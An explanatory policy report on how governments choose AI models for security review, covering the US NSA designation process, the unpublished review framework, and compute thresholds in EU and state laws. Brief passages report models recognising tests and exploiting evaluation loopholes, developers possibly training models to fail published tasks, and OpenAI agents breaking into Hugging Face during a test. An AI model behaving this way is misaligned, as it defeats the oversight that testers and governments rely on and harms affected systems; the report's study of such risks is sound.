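# Which AI models should trigger government review: tests, thresholds and disputes with developers

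## What government review of an AI model is, and what a trigger has to do

Government review of an AI model is an examination by a public body of what the model can do, what harm people could do with it, and how well its developer has guarded against that harm. It can take place in the weeks before release or after it. No government examines every model. Testing takes specialists, computing time and the developer's cooperation, so officials need a way to choose which models to review. A review trigger is the condition that puts a model into review, such as a score on a test of hacking skill or the amount of computing used in training. Governments have tried several triggers but have not settled on one.

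The models in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that can write, code and reason across many subjects and that match or exceed the most capable models in use. What counts as frontier changes as models improve, and published definitions differ. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which counts any general-purpose model that beats every rival that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. American intelligence guidance, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers any general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public tests or similar assessments. Both definitions compare a model with its rivals, so a model can lose its frontier status within a year while remaining just as useful to an attacker.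 Officials therefore cannot rely on the label alone to decide which models to examine.

### How the question became urgent

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its cyber abilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company's testers worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build a complete attack from a flaw it had found. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner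 organisations and more than 40 other maintainers of critical software so that they could repair their systems first.

Anthropic made that choice based on its own tests. On his first day in office in 2025, President Trump had cancelled a requirement that developers submit their safety results to the government. CIO Dive credits Mythos with the reversal that followed. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary early access to models with advanced hacking ability. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to the suspension of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. By August, OpenAI and other developers had also introduced models with abilities like those of Mythos, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), so one company's caution was no longer enough.

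### What reviewers do with early access

Reviewers can often test a model more thoroughly than an outsider could after release. Developers frequently supply versions with the protections reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. Testers can then see what the model can do, as well as what it will do for an ordinary customer.

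They can also warn defenders, so that the people who maintain operating systems, banks and power grids can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. This depends on the right agency having access to the model. In late April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testers had access to Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, did not.

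Reviewers may ask for changes, such as a stronger filter on dangerous requests, or for a delay. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the US government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites a July 8 report that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Access does not always mean review. Defense One lists several arrangements that "access" might cover, including an agency using a model through the company's own service. An intelligence agency may just want a powerful tool for its own work.

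Four public bodies do much of the reviewing, or decide who undergoes it:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the US label for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.
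- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also works by agreement. It has tracked the hacking skill of AI models since 2023 and publishes results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* among them.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel a developer to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, dates its enforcement powers from August 2, 2026. They include demanding access to a model and its source code, with fines for refusal.

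### Three decisions that people run together

A trigger determines only which models officials examine. What the examination finds and what officials do about it are separate questions, though people arguing about review often treat all three as one. A model that meets the trigger may turn out to be harmless, and even a dangerous one may be fit for release with better protection.

Reviewers often begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. They may compare the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stricter treatment begins. OpenAI, for instance, uses thresholds that it calls "High" and "Critical". A model's safeguards also matter, because the public uses the model with these in place. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers add to stop misuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting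 the model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, while a narrow one works on few. Red-teaming is the search for jailbreaks and harmful abilities before attackers find them.

Reviewers also have to judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. Two models with the same benchmark scores can differ widely in marginal risk. Mythos Preview was clearly more capable than its rivals in April, but an equally capable model adds less risk once several others like it are available.

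Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it even once. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining entry. It would not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Given these findings, an official could reasonably favour a normal launch, a restricted one or a postponement.

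European law formally separates evaluating a model from the measures that may follow. *Article 92* sets out the European Commission's power to evaluate a model, and *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to reduce the risk, limits on sale, withdrawal or recall. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Critics in the United States are objecting to different decisions. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects to how the government selects models, complaining that a developer can turn down the programme but not the label. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) is about findings. The senator had read reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its test results, and asked the White House to let publication continue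 where possible. The Center for American Progress objects mainly to the consequences, arguing that export controls on one developer and a request to another for a delay have together created a licensing system, whatever its official name. Someone could accept that argument and still think that officials had picked the right models to examine.

### Two ways for a trigger to be wrong

A trigger can miss a model that warrants review or flag one that does not. As a hypothetical example, suppose that developers release 50 models in a year and 5 of them warrant review, meaning that a well-informed official looking back would have wanted early access. The trigger catches 4 of those 5 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 45.

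| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants review | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Does not warrant review | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 13 | 37 | 50 |

If 5 of 50 models need review, a trigger that catches 80% of those and leaves out 80% of the rest will send 13 models to review, 4 of which need it. The trigger judges individual models quite well, but more than two-thirds of the reviews are unnecessary because the models that don't need review outnumber the others nine to one. A government with a sensible trigger should therefore expect many reviews to find little, and a run of such reviews is only weak evidence that the trigger is bad.

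Raising the score that triggers a review can reduce needless reviews, but it can also miss more of the models that warrant one. In the same hypothetical year, a higher threshold might flag 3 of the 5 models that warrant review and only 2 of the other 45. Officials would then carry out five reviews, three of them worthwhile, and would miss two models instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed model does compared with the burden of a needless review, which falls on different people from the harm.

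A needless review takes up the developer's staff time, exposes some of its trade secrets and may delay the launch. Any delay also affects customers, including those who would have used the model to defend themselves. The review also occupies testers, who are scarce. Christoph describes the EU unit for the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An earlier draft of the American order allowed reviews of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some presidential advisers thought too long, and the final version allows up to 30. If developers held back their launches for the whole period, the nine false alarms in the example would cause 810 days of delay under the draft and 270 under the final order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that a 30-day period lets developers take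 part without delaying releases at all.

When a trigger misses a model that needed review, the developer suffers little at first. The harm falls on people such as the patients of a hospital or the customers of a small bank whose systems attackers break into, and they had no part in choosing the trigger. Misses are also harder to see than false alarms. A company that is wrongly flagged knows it and can complain, but nobody examines the 37 unflagged models, so officials discover the one that needed review only if something goes wrong. They could estimate how often this happens by reviewing a few unflagged models at random. Without such checks, day-to-day pressure probably favours too few reviews, at least until a serious attack reverses it.

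The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI policy as a whole, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed.

### Five properties of a good trigger

A trigger should track danger, particularly the danger a model adds to what is already available. General ability is only a rough guide to this. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged", because the same model may succeed at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model's skill at hacking or biology can therefore be higher or lower than its overall score suggests.

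Officials also need the answer before release, while there is still time to repair software or improve safeguards. A trigger that depends on what users do with a model comes too late, though it may still justify a second review. Timing matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot take them back.

The trigger should be hard to game. A developer who knows the test could train a model to score just below the threshold, or put little effort into drawing out its full ability. Even an honest developer may get a misleading result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Keeping the test secret makes deliberate gaming by developers harder, but it doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise when they are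 being tested.

The resources required limit how widely a government can apply any of this. A developer that keeps records can easily count the operations used in training, but simulated attacks take much more computing. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt and expected better performance with a larger allowance, so even a test of this size may understate what a model can do. A government could screen all 50 models with a simple test and save the intensive tests for those that the screen picks out, provided that the screen does not rule out models that need closer testing.

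Finally, a trigger should treat models with similar abilities alike, whatever the developer's size or standing with the government in power. Outsiders can check this only if they know the rule. In August 2026, the White House finished its framework for testing models but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the companies that have read it are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

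## How the United States designates a "covered frontier model"

The American rule for choosing models is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a secret test of hacking ability, decide how well a model must do on it to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary programme for the companies that build such models. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) share the work. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Department of War through the NSA, which has the largest role.

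### The steps in the order

The process starts with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order requires officials to create and keep up to date. The order does not define that phrase, which could mean finding flaws in software, turning those flaws into working attacks, or breaking into a whole network. A model may do well at one of these and poorly at another, so the choice of tasks will affect which models qualify. Officials will have to update the test as models improve, because a test that every new model passes would not help them decide which ones to designate.

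The NSA's director sets the threshold, but must first consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. None of them can veto the director's choice. Read strictly, the order gives the director only the power to set the threshold, and it has no separate sentence on who decides whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director both powers, which seems right because the order assigns the second to nobody else.

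A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model, and can get an answer without seeing the threshold. It is less clear how the NSA would decide. The order provides for government access to models that have already been designated, but officials can hardly designate an unreleased model without examining it. Presumably the developer would have to supply the model early or share its own test results. It is also unclear whether the time this takes would count towards the review period.

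Once a model has the label, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive a model before the public does, usually to repair vulnerabilities. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, government access could begin on September 1, two months before the public launch. Some press accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), count the 30 days back from the public release rather than from the release to partners.

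The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The label can therefore bring a model to defenders sooner, even if it delays the general release. All of this is voluntary, and the order says that section 3 cannot be read to authorize a licensing requirement.

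### What the order leaves out

Only a model's hacking ability can trigger designation. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, or one that can work for long periods without supervision, is not covered if its cyber score is low. Reviewers might test a covered model for these other abilities while they have it, but that depends on the conditions developers attach to its use, which the order leaves to the framework.

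Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is also absent. The law firm Mintz (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, which rely on compute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so it can work out its position under those state laws long before it could get a decision from the NSA. A model can also be covered under one approach but not the other.

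The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision, does not require the agency to give reasons and provides no procedure for contesting the result. A developer that asks early may still be waiting on its launch date. It could release the model anyway, since the process is voluntary, but it would not know whether the government considered the model covered. The order also has no procedure for removing the label, although a model adds less risk once rivals have caught up with it. Officials could address this by raising the threshold, provided they also apply the new one to older models.

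The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that the review itself creates a security problem, because federal systems would hold sensitive details of several companies' best models in one place, making those systems a target for spies and thieves.

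### The withdrawn May draft

The White House had prepared a similar order in May and then withdrew it. The signed order kept much of the wording, and its passages on finding software flaws and on help for hospitals, banks and utilities are almost the same as in the withdrawn text, which Gizmodo published. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models. The signed version cut the government's maximum access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the people whom the three departments must consult.

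Industry objected mainly to the length of the review. A frontier model earns the most while it is ahead of its rivals, and that lead can be short. Rivals had caught up with Mythos Preview within about four months of its announcement, and a 90-day wait would have used up most of a lead like that. Many reviews might have ended before the 90-day maximum, but a company planning a launch has to allow for the longest case, particularly when officials have no deadline for deciding whether the model qualifies.

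Companies had reasons besides avoiding delay to want a short review. According to the Congressional Research Service, those that take part may face more probing questions about how they designed their models, what data they used and what their own red-teaming found. A longer review also means the developer depends for longer on the agency to keep its unreleased model secure.

A shorter review also has drawbacks, because testers have less time to find out what a model can do and the owners of vulnerable systems may have less time to repair them. No published evidence shows that 30 days is the right compromise. The figure came from a negotiation. Officials could learn from the first few reviews whether it is long enough.

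### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration would not describe its contents or say when it would start. A day later, as staff went through the framework with invited companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it, citing three people familiar with the discussions. Only participating companies would see the details.

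Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. In the fullest description, by Nolan (2026) in Fortune, the framework applies to closed-source models that are close to launch, represent the state of the art and pose a risk to national security, and several officials take part in the review. It does not define "state of the art" or "national-security risk." Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported that open-weight models were exempt.

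If Nolan's description is accurate, the framework may cover more kinds of risk than the order, though this can't be confirmed without the framework's text. The order refers only to cyber capabilities, whereas a "national-security risk" could include help with biological weapons. However, Dahlkamp and colleagues described a framework for vetting cybersecurity risks, so the broader phrase may have no practical effect.

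Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records, and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) says the group also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. The first release, of 132 pages, came within weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything and that the pages revealed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein.

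The government's next response, on October 30, was more informative even though it released nothing. It withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, but had to supply an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out what the index lists:

- A seven-page document dated July 31, 2026, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24. The government cites this as its record of the legal authority for the framework.
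- Another 28 records, 46 pages in all, sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17. They identify trusted partners whom officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The dates of the messages to companies suggest that officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The first message went out the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, so it may concern that model, though the government did not name the model or the developer in the index. The government said the partner names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose some of their own customers and officials approve them.

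As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the records. The lawsuit had not produced any of the framework's text by then, and no copy appears to have leaked. The public still does not know which models have the label, how long a decision takes or who the trusted partners are. It is also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. When Axios asked about this in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

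### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. AI models learn from text, much of it from the internet, so published test questions and their solutions can end up in the training data. A model might then score well because it was trained on the answers, and officials would spend time reviewing a weaker model than they expected. A developer could also train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping its hacking skill on other tasks.

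Publishing the test could also help attackers. A realistic test may rely on unpatched flaws, and the choice of tasks could show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and said the framework was still changing.

These arguments are much weaker when applied to the rules around the test. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In August, a White House official suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that the administration had no obligation to share it widely. By October, the government was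 withholding it partly under an exemption for classified national-security information. The index contains no explanation for the apparent change.

The table below separates the parts of the process, because the risk of publishing differs from one to the next.

| Part of the process | What publication could give away |
|---|---|
| Test tasks | Material for training a model to pass or fail, and possibly flaws that nobody has repaired |
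| Threshold | The score that a developer must stay below to avoid review |
| Timetable, access terms and decision-makers | Little, apart from details of how agencies store and protect models |
| Names of trusted partners | Developers' customer lists, and targets for anyone who wants to steal the model |
| Names of covered models | The existence of an unreleased model with strong hacking skills |

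The government could publish the timetable, the access terms and the decision-makers' names without raising many security concerns. It could also name covered models after their launch, when their existence is no longer secret. The test tasks and the threshold are harder to disclose, although officials could release tasks once they stop using them.

Secrecy makes planning difficult for developers. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge a classified threshold. They can ask about a particular model, but by then they may have spent heavily on training it and promised it to customers. Semafor noted at the time that companies outside the August briefing may also have to decide whether to join a programme without having read its terms.

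People outside the process cannot check whether it works. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. If a covered model later causes harm, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the test was poor, the reviewers made a mistake or nobody could have foreseen the problem. They also cannot estimate how often the trigger misses a dangerous model or flags a harmless one, because both estimates require a list of the models that officials examined.

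The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything similar has happened, but because the partner list is secret, the public might not find out if it did. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the whole idea of "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

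In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter urging the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort.

On balance, the government has a strong case for keeping the current test secret but a weak one for keeping the rules secret. But publishing the rules would not let outsiders check the NSA's threshold. For that, the government would need to show the test and its results to someone independent with a security clearance, such as an inspector general or congressional committee staff.

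### CAISI's part

The order has the NSA decide which models qualify as covered frontier models. It does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which would seem an obvious choice for the job. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI, though that is more than it had in the May draft. The NSA knows more than CAISI about real attacks, but it also has a use for powerful hacking tools in its own intelligence work.

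Before the order, NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI therefore had agreed access to unreleased models from five leading developers a month before the president gave the central role to the NSA. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of test results.

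In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report, described a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work should be public. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, went further, claiming that CAISI was under a stop-work order.

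The other accounts do not support a complete halt to testing. The Journal's unnamed sources described a pause in publication, and Senator Budd's letter to the White House was also about publication. CAISI could have continued testing and given its results only to officials and developers. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency is testing in private or has stopped, and Ball may have known of an instruction that the Journal's sources did not mention.

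Government testing continued in some form. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Neither example shows that CAISI did the testing. It is unclear whether CAISI has resumed publishing and whether the NSA relies on its results.

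Staffing could limit what either body can do. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building the benchmark, or with what resources. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in remarks reported by PYMNTS that the government had not hired the experts it needed, and called the resulting system "almost vibes-based". He spoke before officials finished the framework, so his criticism may be out of date. If CAISI published its own unclassified tests of the same models, outsiders could compare the results with the NSA's decisions without seeing the classified benchmark.

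## Training compute and company size as triggers

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois decide which AI models their laws cover without testing them. The laws cover a model if its developer used more than a set amount of computing to train it, and the three states also consider the developer's revenue. In those states, developers of covered models mainly have to publish safety information and report incidents, rather than have officials examine the models. A government could use the same criteria to choose models for examination, but any weakness in the criteria would affect that choice too.

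### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute, which they count in operations (FLOP), with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token of text, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only these "active" parameters.

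For a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text, multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Hardware records give a second estimate. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 30,000 chips would finish this training run in about 93 days. An auditor could compare the two estimates and ask about any large gap.

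Legislators like compute thresholds partly because developers can estimate compute before training starts, so officials can hear about a model months before its release. Nobody has to design a test, keep it secret or argue over whether the testers tried hard enough. A model also can't change its training compute figure by behaving differently when it detects a test.

Training compute also roughly tracks cost. At $2 an hour for each chip, the example run would cost about $130 million, so a high compute threshold excludes most start-ups and universities.

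### The lines in European and state law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

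The American threshold is ten times higher. California's law, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" has trained, or intends to train, a model with that much computing, so the law can apply from the start of training. The law places fuller duties on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two tests. New York first wrote its own definition, but its final version follows California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

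| Law | Compute line | What counts towards it | Revenue test for fuller duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Computing meant to improve the model before release, including the creation of synthetic training data | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | $500 million | January 2026 |
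| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Original training and later training | $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | $500 million | January 2027 |

In California, a developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model. The revenue test uses last year's sales, which can be a poor guide to a company's resources. If both trained frontier models, a new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product would escape the fuller duties, while a small AI subsidiary of a large retailer would not.

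Start-ups that adapt other companies' models are mostly outside these laws. California counts later fine-tuning toward a model's computing total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or plans to use. On the most natural reading, a start-up that makes small changes to someone else's model does not have the original developer's computing counted toward its own total. New York also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

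Both California and New York narrowed their bills. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments to SB 53, made to meet opponents' concerns, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. According to a National Law Review summary, New York's 2025 version required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in computing and to have used more than 10^26 operations. It also covered some smaller models that learn from frontier models, a category missing from California's definition.

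### The same ability from less computing

At 9.6 × 10^25, the example model is well above the European line and 4% short of the American one. Suppose it can carry out a cyberattack that worries officials. As researchers find better training methods and better data, other developers can reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls sixfold each year, it will be about 1.6 × 10^25 after one year, still above the European line. After two years it will be about 2.7 × 10^24, below both lines, although a model trained with that amount would be just as dangerous.

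The sixfold figure is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relationship:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability a developer gains from more computing, and b reflects the quality of its methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes within each of three generations, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6 a year.

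The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k differs between Llama generations. The original Llama models imply a fivefold gain each year, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. The table below applies all three estimates to the example model.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until below the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 20 months |
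| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result because they could not explain why extra computing seemed to help those models so little. But even a fourfold gain would bring the example model under the European threshold in less than two years. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, and with no gain the thresholds would not become outdated.

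They also had too little data to check whether gains are as fast at 10^25 operations as at much smaller scales. Their scale measures general ability, weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, so the computing needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking, could fall faster or slower than the average.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, so for years outsiders could only compare the thresholds in state laws with guesses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some direct evidence on December 4, 2026, when he reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company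 as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". It also notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws count as well.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall outside the state definitions of a frontier model, although those laws were plainly meant to cover the company. It may still be a frontier developer because of its other models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If they did, the state threshold covered the models that caused the most alarm in 2026 and missed those just behind them, which is a better result than "most" suggests. Anthropic has not said which models exceeded the threshold.

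According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. A lower threshold might still not have brought the incident under California's reporting rules, because most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or very large losses.

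The disclosure also showed how hard it is for outsiders to check a compute figure. Anthropic said that public estimates had generally been too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the disclosure considered a figure a quarter as large. Part of the difficulty is that chips can work with numbers of different precision. An operation on less precise numbers takes less time, but the state laws count every operation equally. Officials with access to a developer's records could estimate compute much more accurately than Nesov, but the state laws let developers determine for themselves whether they are covered.

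### Reinforcement learning, distillation and computing during use

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, and the training process rewards successful attempts. Reinforcement learning has become a major source of progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, owe much to it, and Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

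*Anthropic の研究* (2026), by oaoage, relays figures from Kaplan that show how much a model's ability can change after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability. That ten-point rise equals the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much bigger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss.

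The size of the pretraining run is therefore a poor guide to ability. The case against total compute is less clear, because the state laws count reinforcement learning in the total. The laws would miss this progress only if later training uses little compute relative to the ability it adds, and loss figures can't show whether it does.

Whether a model is covered can also depend on how the later stage of training is counted. Suppose the developer of the example model then uses reinforcement learning to train it on 1.5 trillion tokens from the model's own attempts at tasks. By the formula, this adds 3.6 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 9.96 × 10^25, just below the 10^26 threshold. But producing those attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds another 1.2 × 10^24 and puts the total just over the threshold. California's law counts "computing for" reinforcement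 learning, which most naturally includes producing the attempts, but a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

Distillation is a more serious problem for any compute threshold. It means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so that the student gains some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take only 9 × 10^23 operations. The EU also counts the compute used to create synthetic data. If the example model produced all 5 trillion tokens, that would add 4 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to about half of the EU threshold. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the extra compute behind them would distort it.

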